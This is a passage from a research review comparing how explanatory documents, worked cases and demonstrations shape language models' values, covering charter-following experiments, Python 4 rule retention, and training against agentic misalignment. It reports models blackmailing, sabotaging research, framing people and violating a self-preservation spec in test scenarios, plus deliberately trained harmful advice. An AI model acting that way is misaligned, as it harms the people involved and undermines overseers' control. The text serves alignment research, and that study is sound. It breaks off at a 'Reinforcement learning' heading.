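Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models: Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral Nemo and Granite. They had to reconstruct parts of the method because some of the original data and scoring code were not public. They first trained each model on documents about affordability, documents about America, or neither, and then either trained it on the conversations about cheese or skipped that step. This gave six versions of each model.

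Documents about America might make a model more pro-American regardless of what it later learns about cheese. Baines and colleagues wanted to know whether the documents also changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. They measured this with an interaction contrast. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the trait, the contrast is

[*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese)] − [*T*(documents, no cheese) − *T*(no documents, no cheese)]

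The first bracket is the benefit of the documents when the model also trains on the demonstrations, and the second is their benefit without the demonstrations. Suppose the documents raise the score from 30 to 50 in a model trained without the cheese conversations, and from 35 to 55 in a model trained with them. The benefit is 20 points in both cases, so the contrast is zero. If the score of the model trained with them had instead risen from 35 to 70, the contrast would be 15 points.

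The results, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | **+16.0** |
| Gemma | **+11.5** | +4.3 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.8 | **+9.2** |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+19.9** | +1.0 |
| Granite | **+8.4** | **+6.2** |

The six bold results are clearly positive, one is marginal, and the other five are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chance alone would rarely produce six clear positives in twelve cases, so the interaction seems real in some models. But only Granite showed it clearly for both values. Llama had the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. Each result comes from one seed, so retraining might give a different pattern.

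The documents can succeed even when the contrast is near zero. In Qwen, documents about affordability increased the preference for affordable things by a similar amount with and without the cheese conversations. A developer who only wanted that preference would count this as a success. In Llama and OLMo, however, models trained on both the affordability documents and the cheese conversations did no better than models trained on only the conversations.

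A positive contrast can also be misleading. OLMo was less pro-American after training on both the documents and the cheese conversations than after training on the documents alone. Its contrast was still positive because the conversations lowered the score even more without the documents. The documents made this drop smaller rather than helping the model find the intended value in the demonstrations.

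These results weaken the claim that explained principles reliably settle what an ambiguous demonstration means. They are less relevant to the reduction in training data in the agentic misalignment test, where the demonstrations directly showed the desired behaviour and Baines and colleagues reproduced the main result.

### Demonstrations that include ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues looked for ways to make the demonstrations themselves more effective. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it did harm in an average of 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

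The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI agent faced a dilemma much like those in the test. It was filtered to keep only transcripts where the agent did no harm. Even with such similar examples, training only reduced the rate of harm to 15%.

For the next version, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt when generating the responses, then removed those instructions before training. The best set of instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The agents still declined to do harm, but their responses contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when they limited some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

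The 12-point difference between 15% and 3% is this work's closest measure of the benefit of explanations, but it does not come from comparing explained actions with unexplained ones. In a published example from the first version, an agent that inspects ships considers sabotaging a rival system but decides against it, already giving as one reason that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example from the second version, an agent that could falsify performance data explains why this would be wrong, then plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels. The added instructions therefore gave the agent fuller reasons and also changed what it did.

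#### What the 28-fold saving compares

Training on about 85 million tokens of the improved transcripts reduced the rate of harm to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same result with only 3 million tokens of "difficult advice", a dataset of the conversations mentioned earlier in which the user faces the dilemma. This is the reported 28-fold reduction in training data.

This number is not a data-equivalence factor for explanations, because both datasets contain explanations. They differ in several other ways:

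| | Agent dilemmas | Difficult advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the dilemma | The AI | The user |
| What the assistant does | Acts, often with tools | Gives advice |
| How it resembles the test | Closely | Loosely |
| How the response was improved | Extra instructions in the prompt | Extra instructions, then a rewrite to match the constitution |
| Amount of text for about 1% harm | 85 million tokens | 3 million tokens |

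The saving also depends on whether it is counted in tokens or examples. The agent transcripts average about 3,000 tokens, so 85 million tokens is about 28,000 transcripts. One advice conversation, chosen at random from those Kutasov and colleagues published, is roughly 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens. If that length is typical, 3 million tokens is about 2,500 conversations, and the saving in examples is about 11-fold.

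In the published conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval on more of the network. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It explains that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should weigh the trade-offs, and suggests faster ways to get approval. The model practises reasoning about oversight, but it never has to decide whether to accept its own shutdown.

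Most of the effect depended on the last step in writing these conversations, in which a copy of Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely. Without this step, the trained model did harm in 19% of runs, only 3 percentage points less than before training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

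Training on advice about dilemmas therefore had little effect unless the responses were very good. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Researchers could do so by removing only the reasons from the rewritten conversations, then comparing training with and without the reasons at several amounts of data.

There is also too little data to tell how the 12-point benefit changes with scale. The improved agent transcripts have two measurements, 3% at about 30 million tokens and 1% at 85 million, but the original transcripts have only one, 15% at 30 million. At 85 million tokens, the benefit would be 4 points if the original transcripts' rate had also fallen by two thirds, to 5%, and 14 points if it had stayed at 15%.

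The model trained on the advice data also got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, a result the 28-fold figure does not include. It did better than models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of agent dilemmas. Because the advice looks so unlike the test, the improvement is also less likely to come from memorising how to respond to one kind of scenario.

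### Larger sets of explanatory documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They suspected that Claude did harm in the test partly because it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The stories might change what the model expects an AI to do, and a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does.

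In one experiment, 14 million tokens of such stories significantly reduced harm, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the test. A large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, a varied collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered it from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested.

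Training on 300 million tokens of documents left a blackmail rate of 25%, while training on 3 million tokens of advice left about 1% harm. This does not show that documents are worse than advice, because the experiments started from different models. The document experiments used models that had gone through only light fine-tuning and blackmailed in over 60% of runs. The advice experiments used the finished Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved harmfully in 22% of runs across three scenarios. Training on documents therefore had much more harmful behaviour to remove.

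The curve for documents shows that training on more documents helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from explanation. It also can't show how many demonstrations the documents would replace, because every model was then trained on the same general conversations, so the number of demonstrations didn't vary with the amount of explanatory text. The smaller sets of documents were not random samples of the larger ones, although Kutasov and colleagues expect this made little difference.

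The kind of document mattered as well as the amount. The best results came from text that resembled ordinary web pages, articles and podcasts, or that discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. When Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into questions and answers with much the same content, models trained on the result recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more details. The documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values.

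Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they did more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, so part of what they learned was knowledge about Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Most of these experiments used models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku classes. Kutasov and colleagues report no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and say the methods might work less well or need changes as models become more capable. Anthropic has used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But it also changed other parts of its training over the same period, so progress between Claude models can't replace a comparison of training with and without explanations at several model sizes.

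## Does teaching values through documents require a large model?

Baines and colleagues compared models from 4B to about 110B parameters. Training on documents that explained a set of rules had almost no effect on the 4B model's choices and a large effect on the 12B model's, but the effect did not grow steadily with size above 12B. Other researchers have changed the character or values of models with only 4B to 8B parameters, so the size a model needs seems to depend on what it is being taught and the training method.

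### An invented job with two possible motives

In the task, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews in a fictional world. Its motive could be either to follow the charter mentioned earlier or to spend as little as possible.

The charter never mentions cost. A crew qualifies for a voyage if its skill rating at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. Among the qualifying crews, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year. The dispatcher breaks ties by choosing the crew with more days since its last assignment, then more deferrals that quarter, then a lower registry rank.

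One demonstration concerns a five-day voyage for three sailors, with a difficulty of 4. All five crews have the required specialty. Each charges a starting fee, a daily rate for each sailor (so the rate counts 15 times) and a supplement for the specialty:

| Crew | Skill | Cost in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 + 15 × 20 + 65 = 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 + 15 × 15 + 50 = 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 + 15 × 30 + 100 = 795 |
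| Jorra | 2 | 245 + 15 × 35 + 45 = 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 + 15 × 45 + 110 = 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and is also the cheapest, so both motives favor Kest. The assistant names Kest in one line, without giving a reason. All 8,192 demonstrations in the main experiment are ambiguous in this way.

In the test, the two motives lead to different choices of crew. For example, if Uvara's starting fee were 100 instead of 235, its total would be 375. A dispatcher that wanted to save money would then choose Uvara, but the charter would still require Kest.

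Before the demonstrations, each model went through one of three kinds of midtraining. One group trained on general text mixed with documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on general text mixed with documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. The control group trained on general text alone. The documents resemble ordinary writing such as memos, audit reports and newspaper articles, and they explain what the dispatcher is trying to achieve and how a particular rule serves that aim. For example, one explains that keeping to the listed criteria lets auditors check a decision weeks later. All three groups received the same total amount of midtraining text, then the same instruction training and demonstrations.

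The benefit *B* is the share of test choices that follow the charter after training on the charter documents, minus the same share in the control arm. The control arm never sees the charter, so *B* includes the effect of learning the rules as well as the reasons for them.

### The benefit at each size and amount

In the table below, *D* is the amount of charter text, and the number of demonstrations is fixed. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that follow the charter with the documents, the percentage without them, and the difference.

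| Charter documents (tokens) | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 11 − 12 = **−1** | 18 − 21 = **−3** | | |
| 5M | 11 − 10 = **+1** | 39 − 29 = **+10** | 48 − 40 = **+8** | |
| 19M | | 49 − 18 = **+31** | 46 − 32 = **+14** | 84 − 53 = **+31** (20M, older training recipe) |
| 50M | 12 − 9 = **+3** | 65 − 22 = **+43** | 62 − 26 = **+36** | |
| 190M | | | 75 − 43 = **+32** | 90 − 37 = **+53** |

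The 4B model followed the charter in about a tenth of cases, regardless of what it was trained on. The 12B model benefited more with each increase in data from 5M tokens upwards. With this training recipe, the documents start to help at a model size somewhere between 4B and 12B parameters.

Above 12B, the benefit does not grow steadily with size. The 27B Gemma model benefited less than the 12B one for all three amounts of text that both received. GLM-4.5-Air benefited most, but it comes from a different family and uses only 12B of its 110B parameters for any one token, so by that measure it is closer in size to the 12B Gemma model than to the 27B one.

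Each cell comes from one seed, so its score may depend heavily on chance. At 27B, the control arm's score ranged from 26% to 43%. With 3,000 test choices per cell, sampling error is only about one point, so most of this variation must come from training. The control runs used different amounts of general text, but their scores show no trend with the amount, so the variation is most likely due to chance.

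Averaging the four control scores, which gives 35%, reduces the noise. Measured against this average, the 27B model's benefit is 13, 11, 27 and 40 points. The apparent fall between 50M and 190M tokens disappears, but the 27B model is still behind the 12B model at 50M. It is therefore more believable that the benefit grows with more documents than that the models above the threshold rank in any particular order.

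#### What the token counts include

The token counts in the table include repeated text. Each model trained on its charter documents four times, so 190M tokens means 47.5M distinct tokens, or about 48,000 documents. The general text mixed in with them doubles the total amount of training.

The smallest runs were also very short. Each parameter update used about 262,000 tokens, so a run with 1M tokens of charter documents made only about eight updates. The first row is therefore weak evidence of what either model could learn. Runs with 50M tokens made about 380 updates, so the 4B model's failure there is more informative.

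Adding documents also added variety, because the charter set included all 68 document types only at the 50M level and above. The growth down each column could therefore come from more text, more updates or more varied text.

#### Documents about saving money

The documents about minimising cost provide a second test of the same models, with the benefit measured as the increase in the share of choices that go to the cheapest crew. With 50M tokens, the increase was 0 percentage points for the 4B model, 12 for the 12B model and 3 for the 27B model. With 190M tokens, it was 37 points for both the 27B model and GLM-4.5-Air.

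Again, the 4B model showed no benefit, and the benefit did not rise steadily with model size. These documents had less room to make a difference because the control models trained on 50M tokens of general text already chose the cheapest crew in 66% to 84% of cases.

### Why did the 4B model not respond?

The 4B model could apply the charter. In a separate condition, every demonstration showed a case where the motives conflicted and the dispatcher followed the charter. The 4B model then followed it in 94% to 96% of test cases, whichever midtraining it had received. Small models failed in the mathematics experiments because they could not write long solutions without mistakes, but this task requires only a one-line answer.

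Baines and colleagues say that midtraining never influenced the 4B model, but one of their own results suggests that the model did learn something from the documents. When 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) clearly favoured the charter, the 4B model that had read 50M tokens of charter documents followed it in 26% of cases. The other eight 4B runs with the same demonstrations scored between 11% and 13%. This is only one run, but the gap is large. The model may have gained knowledge from the documents that ambiguous demonstrations did not bring out.

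The 4B model's starting point explains only part of its failure. It may have favoured the cheapest crew more strongly before training on the documents, in which case the same change in odds would have altered fewer of its choices. But at 50M tokens, the documents multiplied the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one by only 1.4 at 4B, compared with 7 at 12B and 5 at 27B. If they had multiplied the 4B model's odds by 7 as well, it would have followed the charter in about 40% of cases instead of 12%.

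The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, may explain some of the rest. All four models used the same rate in midtraining, but smaller models often train best with a higher one.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, show how much the amount and type of documents can matter. They trained models on documents saying that AIs behave badly only in a context marked by a newly invented token. They then trained the models to give harmful advice in that context and checked whether the bad behaviour spread beyond it. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, the documents had no consistent effect at 30B, worked at 120B and gave mixed results at 550B. But O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the amount and type of documents by experimenting on the 120B model, and they conclude that size was not the most important factor. If they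 had tuned the method on the 30B model, it might have started working at a different size.

More text did not always help in these experiments either. For the 120B model, 10M tokens of documents had little effect and 300M worked best. With 1.8B tokens, the rate of harmful behaviour on unfamiliar tests rose again, from 19% to 26%, possibly because these documents describe a lot of bad behaviour. With enough repetition, the model may learn that behaviour more strongly than the statement about where it belongs. The charter documents do not carry this risk, and GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter about equally often after 190M tokens (90%) and 1B tokens (89%).

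### A few clear demonstrations can replace the documents

The charter documents gave almost no benefit when every demonstration clearly favoured the charter. All three arms followed the charter in 92% to 99% of cases at every model size, and the documents changed the score by between −2 and +3 points compared with the control. This test covers only rules that the demonstrations used.

Far fewer clear demonstrations also had a large effect. The next table compares the charter documents with replacing 164 of the ambiguous demonstrations by clear ones (percentage of choices that follow the charter):

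| Model and amount of midtraining | Neither | Documents | 164 clear demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 50M | 9 | 12 | 11 | 26 |
| 12B, 50M | 22 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| 27B, 50M | 26 | 62 | 84 | 89 |
| 27B, 190M | 43 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M | 37 | 90 | 77 | 92 |

The last two columns for the 4B model come from a slightly different set of test cases. GLM-4.5-Air's 77% is probably an underestimate because 11% of its answers were unreadable.

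At 12B, 50M tokens of documents had exactly the same effect as 164 clear demonstrations. The demonstrations had a larger effect than the documents at 27B, but a smaller one in GLM-4.5-Air. A developer who can write a few hundred examples that separate the intended motive from its rival may therefore not need the documents for that purpose, at least with models of 12B or 27B.

The pattern matches the earlier calculation about ambiguous examples, where a lasting benefit shrank quickly once a few examples distinguished the two principles. With the clear demonstrations included, the documents' benefit fell from 43 points to 23 at 12B and from 53 to 15 in GLM-4.5-Air, and it grew only at 4B.

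### Rules that no demonstration used

The two charter rules that the demonstrations left out were the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-break on deferrals. Baines and colleagues tested these rules on models that had learned from clear demonstrations of the other five, after 190M tokens of midtraining:

| Model | Control | With charter documents | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% | 11 points |
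| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | 34 points |

The same documents had added at most 2 points on the five demonstrated rules. The benefit therefore lasted only where the demonstrations left something out, which is what we would expect if explanations lowered the error floor. More demonstrations of the five rules would probably not teach the control model a weekly limit that was absent from its training data.

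But even GLM-4.5-Air made the wrong choice in almost half of the cases that depended on an undemonstrated rule, although it almost always applied the demonstrated rules correctly. Baines and colleagues found similarly weak transfer in a second task about an invented programming language.

The larger benefit in the larger model fits the hypothesis that size helps models apply explanations to new cases. The 12B model's lack of major improvement on these two rules also fits, but that model had read fewer documents and learned from ambiguous demonstrations. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each model was trained with only one seed and the models came from two different families.

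### Was it the explanations or the worked cases?

About half of the charter documents follow a case through to a decision. In one memo, four crews are tied at 14 voyages that year and 18 days since the last one. Pearltide gets the voyage because it has four deferrals, more than the others. The memo also corrects an operator who had chosen Foxstar because of its registry rank. Such a memo is close to a demonstration written as prose. The other half only describe the practice and its purpose.

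Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases in the 12B model's documents with the same amount of descriptive text. After ambiguous demonstrations, the model followed the charter in 37% of cases instead of 65%. The control scored 22%, so replacing the worked cases cut the benefit by about two thirds, from 43 percentage points to 15.

The remaining 15 points do not measure the effect of explanation alone, because the descriptive documents could still include short illustrations. In one, Nettlewave has three deferrals this quarter and Pinewake only one, so the dispatcher cannot move on to registry numbers. A reader can easily tell from this which crew should get the voyage.

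The 28-point loss also doesn't show how well worked cases would do alone, because no model was trained only on worked cases, without explanations of their purpose. If such a model also scored 65%, the explanations would have added nothing. If it scored 40%, the combination would matter more than either part.

The worked cases may have taught the model how to carry out a complicated rule rather than which motive to adopt. Removing them from the documents about cost made almost no difference. The 12B model chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time without them and 81% with them, compared with 69% in the control arm. Finding the lowest total takes one kind of calculation, while following the charter can take several comparisons in a fixed order. The 164 clear demonstrations also made up for much of the effect of removing the worked cases. When the demonstrations were included, the model followed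 the charter 80% of the time without the worked cases and 88% with them.

In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues removed worked cases for only the two undemonstrated rules. They report that the benefit on those rules was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in the 27B model. The factor could be the share lost or the share kept, so the remaining benefit would be between 9 and 25 points in GLM-4.5-Air and between 4 and 7 in the 27B model. On either reading, the models learned something from description alone about rules they had never seen applied, but less than they learned from description with examples.

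Other documents about values raise the same question. A story in which an assistant refuses to change a boiler reading is close to a demonstration, even without a chat format. A developer who trains a model on both such stories and explanations cannot credit all of the improvement to the explanations.

### The older evidence for a size threshold

The idea that broad principles work only in large models has an earlier source in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). Kundu, Bai and colleagues asked whether a model could learn good behaviour from the single principle "do what's best for humanity". They used Constitutional AI, in which a model's judgements, guided by written principles, replace human feedback.

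A 175B model read a version of the principle and chose the better of two responses to a question. Kundu and colleagues then used these choices to train preference models, which score responses. They trained five sizes, from 6.4B to 175B, on the same data. The tests included questions such as whether an AI would agree that it should shape the world's politics and economy to serve its own goals. A good preference model scores the harmless answer above the risky one.

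Performance jumped between 52B and 175B, and the broad principle seemed to work only at 175B. But there was a similar jump for preference models trained on choices made with narrower principles, each written for a specific trait such as a desire for power, so the breadth of the principle was not the only difficulty. The smaller models trained with the broad principle also learned to recognise ordinary harmful responses fairly well.

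These results are weaker evidence about explanations than they seem, because only the model making the choices was given the principle. The preference models were trained on those choices without the reasons for them, so this was training on examples. Smaller models had trouble inferring a broad principle from thousands of judgements, and they might have done better if their training data had stated it.

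### Small models that learned values

More recent experiments suggest that much smaller models can take on values, although few of them isolate the effect of explanation.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave 11 characters to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. One character, which puts humanity's flourishing first, comes from the principle that Kundu and colleagues used. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model read the statements and wrote responses in character, and the small model learned to prefer these to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on those too.

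To measure the effect of training, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had another model identify the choice. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training, it was 0.87, so models from different families had moved towards the same characters.

A 4B Gemma model could therefore take on a character, while another of the same size barely responded to the charter documents. The training data could explain the difference, because the larger model's responses showed the intended character directly, while the shipping demonstrations hid the intended motive. The reflections do state values, but no comparison shows how much they added for the 4B model in particular.

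*Alignment midtraining for animals* tests documents more directly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on question-and-answer pairs. Part of this difference may come from the documents containing much more text. Still, about 5M tokens had a large effect on the 8B model, while a similar amount raised the 12B model's charter score by only 10 points. The 8B model had already seen concern for animals many times in pretraining, whereas the charter was new to the 12B model and required it to apply exact rules.

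Attempts to have small models improve themselves have worked less well. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) had Llama 3 8B use written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful questions, then trained it on the new versions. After further training on preferences chosen by GPT-4o, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. But the model's helpfulness score dropped by about 10%, and it sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over.

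Zhang suggests that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The experiment gives little support for this because it did not include a larger model. Zhang also traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the rewritten answers, which a developer could filter out before training.

Models of similar size can also differ in how well they criticise themselves. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of 7B to 9B parameters after removing their safety training. Self-criticism made the Llama-based models much less harmful but helped the others less. A developer's conclusion about whether 8B parameters are enough could therefore depend on which model they tried.

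## Does the benefit survive further training?

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned from explanations, so the benefit also depends on the kind and amount of later training. In one task, training on fewer than two hundred examples that contradicted the explanations removed nearly all of the benefit. Unrelated training has sometimes eroded the benefit and sometimes left most of it intact, and the results for reinforcement learning conflict.

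### A few examples that contradict the explanation

In the main version of the shipping task, every demonstration was consistent with both the charter and the aim of saving money. Baines and colleagues also ran a version in which 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) showed the dispatcher picking the cheapest crew when the charter required a different one. Each cell below is the percentage of choices that follow the charter with the documents, minus the percentage without them.

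| Model and charter documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 conflicting demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M tokens | 65 − 22 = **43** | 9 − 8 = **1** |
| Gemma 3 27B, 50M | 62 − 26 = **36** | 8 − 6 = **2** |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M | 75 − 43 = **32** | 5 − 10 = **−5** |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B), 190M | 90 − 37 = **53** | 13 − 5 = **8** |

More documents gave little protection. After 1B tokens of them, GLM-4.5-Air still followed the charter in only 17% of cases.

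The earlier odds calculation allows for such a reversal, since in it two strong examples outweighed an explanation. But it also predicts that the documents should multiply the odds by the same factor with or without conflicting examples. With ambiguous demonstrations, the documents multiplied GLM-4.5-Air's odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one by about 19. After the conflicting examples, the factor fell to about 3. If it had stayed at 19, the model would have followed the charter in about half of cases.

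Fine-tuning may depart from Bayes' rule here because it makes larger updates on examples that the model predicts badly. A model that firmly follows the charter gives the cheapest crew a low probability, so a conflicting example may change that model more than it changes the control model.

The documents also lost most of their influence when Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on demonstrations of which 10% clearly favoured the charter, 10% clearly favoured saving money and the rest were ambiguous. The documents would have kept their influence if the two clear kinds had cancelled out. But the model may have learned to mix the two motives, since neither explains all of the demonstrations.

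The one clear exception was GLM-4.5-Air trained on documents about minimising cost. It chose the cheapest crew 37 percentage points more often than the control, and the gap was still 37 points (46% against 9%) after 164 demonstrations that favoured the charter. In the same test, the 27B model's gap fell from 37 points to 6. Each result comes from one training run, and about a tenth of GLM-4.5-Air's answers were unreadable after the conflicting demonstrations.

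#### The model can still recite the charter

GLM-4.5-Air could still answer questions about the charter after it had mostly stopped following it. Baines and colleagues compared the model that followed the charter in 90% of cases with the one that followed it in 13%. The two did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the seven clauses and listed the criteria about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to favour rules over profit in other situations, such as when a cheaper supplier competes with one that a fairness policy puts next in line. A developer who tested only what the models said about the charter would have missed the drop in how often they followed it.

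The difference appeared when following the charter cost money. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew charged than the cheapest crew. The model trained on ambiguous demonstrations followed the charter about equally often at every price difference, while the model trained with conflicting demonstrations followed it less often as the difference grew. In a related test on the 27B model, a reminder that named the charter and told the model to follow it had no significant effect, and only a prompt that set out the rules in full did.

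### Opposing examples on the agentic misalignment test

Li and colleagues had reported that their midtraining protects models against conflicting examples. To check this, Baines and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses that violated the spec on self-preservation, and used them to replace a fraction of the roughly 10,000 good demonstrations. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B then did harm:

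| Share of opposing demonstrations | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | higher than with documents |

Just under 200 opposing examples increased the rate of harm fivefold in the model that had read the documents. When 20% of the demonstrations opposed the spec, the model did harm as often as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the demonstrations opposed the spec.

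The documents still helped at every dose. At 2%, their benefit on Qwen2.5-32B was 34 points, compared with 38 without opposing examples, so almost all of it survived as measured by *B*. The loss was larger when measured in odds, since the documents reduced the odds of harm by a factor of about 12 without opposing examples and about 4 with them.

Li and colleagues' published curve is flatter, which Baines and colleagues attribute to its starting point. With no opposing examples, the model trained on documents does harm in about 50% of runs on this curve, but in 5% under the same condition in Li and colleagues' main comparison. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse, because it did harm in about 70% of runs before training. Results from the new runs and the released models both agree with the 5% figure.

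The benefit may have lasted better here than in the shipping task because the other 98% of the demonstrations showed the intended behaviour, while the other demonstrations in the shipping task were ambiguous. The 200 bad examples may have had so much influence against 9,800 good ones because good behaviour in an ordinary conversation is weak evidence of good values, since a model with bad values would often behave the same way. For example, if each good example were 1.1 times as likely under good values as under bad ones, and each bad example were 1,000 times as likely under bad values as under good ones, the 200 bad examples would outweigh the 9,800 good ones.

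### More demonstrations of the same rules

Demonstrations can also weaken explained rules without contradicting them. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and wrote documents about it. Four of its rules appeared in later demonstrations, including the rule that every line ends with two semicolons. Four others appeared only in the documents, including the rules that operators such as AND must be in capitals and that [-2] removes the second item from a list.

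They then tested how often models used the four undemonstrated rules in problems designed to call for them. Models that had not read the documents did so in about 1% of cases at most, so these percentages are almost the same as the benefit:

| Model | Document tokens | No demonstrations | 256 training examples | 1,024 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22M | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
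| Gemma 4 31B | 56M | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 200M | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40M | 39.1% | 41.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40M | 49.2% | 45.5% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 40M | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |

In all six cases, the models used the rules much less after 1,024 examples of further training than before it. In the first three rows, where the amount of text grows with the model, the share of the initial score that remained rose from 19% for the 12B model to 41% for the 31B model and 66% for GLM-4.5-Air. When every model was trained on 40M tokens, the shares were 21%, 53% and 26%. GLM-4.5-Air's advantage in the first three rows is therefore probably due largely to the extra text, since it was trained on 200M tokens there. The comparison of sizes also mixes two model families, and each cell comes from one midtraining run.

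Each demonstration may have counted as weak evidence against the missing rules. Baines and colleagues chose only problems whose solutions did not use those rules, but the model had no information about this selection. Suppose a real feature of the language would appear in 1% of programs. Each program without it is then about 1% more likely if the feature does not exist. The largest training set contained about 920 Python 4 programs, which together would multiply the odds against the feature by about 10,000. This is the earlier problem of examples that look neutral but slightly favour the wrong rule.

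That account doesn't explain why the 31B model used capitalised operators more often after 256 examples than before, with either amount of documents. Fine-tuning may also have caused some general forgetting, which Baines and colleagues could have measured by training the models on the same amount of unrelated material.

Testing only whether the programs worked would not have revealed the loss. Models solved more problems as the number of demonstrations grew, including problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. They mostly worked around those rules, for example by multiplying matrices with ordinary list operations instead of the language's own operator.

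### Training on unrelated material

*Alignment midtraining for animals* provides a short curve for later training that has nothing to do with the explained value. The first column counts ordinary instruction-following examples that Llama 3.1 8B trained on after the animal welfare data:

| Unrelated examples | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
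| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The first 2,500 examples closed most of the gap by lowering the score of the model trained on documents. The rest of the gap closed because the other model improved. The researchers suspect that the format of the later examples helped that model, so the final tie does not show that the documents had lost all their effect.

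Other models have kept such effects through far more training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text described AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations and explained why they rejected the alternative. On multiple-choice questions about those situations, this text reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The researchers then trained the models on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without the text and 9% with it, a benefit of 25 points.

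O'Brien and colleagues also trained on about 258M tokens of unrelated conversations after their documents and before the harmful-advice training. In the 120B model, the documents, which described bad behaviour as belonging to a marked context, still reduced misaligned answers outside that context from 41% to 17% on unfamiliar tests.

The amount of later training doesn't explain these differences. The animal welfare documents contained 5.12M tokens, probably far more than the 5,000 short examples that followed, yet their advantage disappeared. The researchers suggest that the order of training matters, because they added the documents to a model that could already follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues trained a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues started from a base model, which fits this suggestion. But the studies also differ in model size, training method and how closely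 the tests match the documents.

### Reinforcement learning

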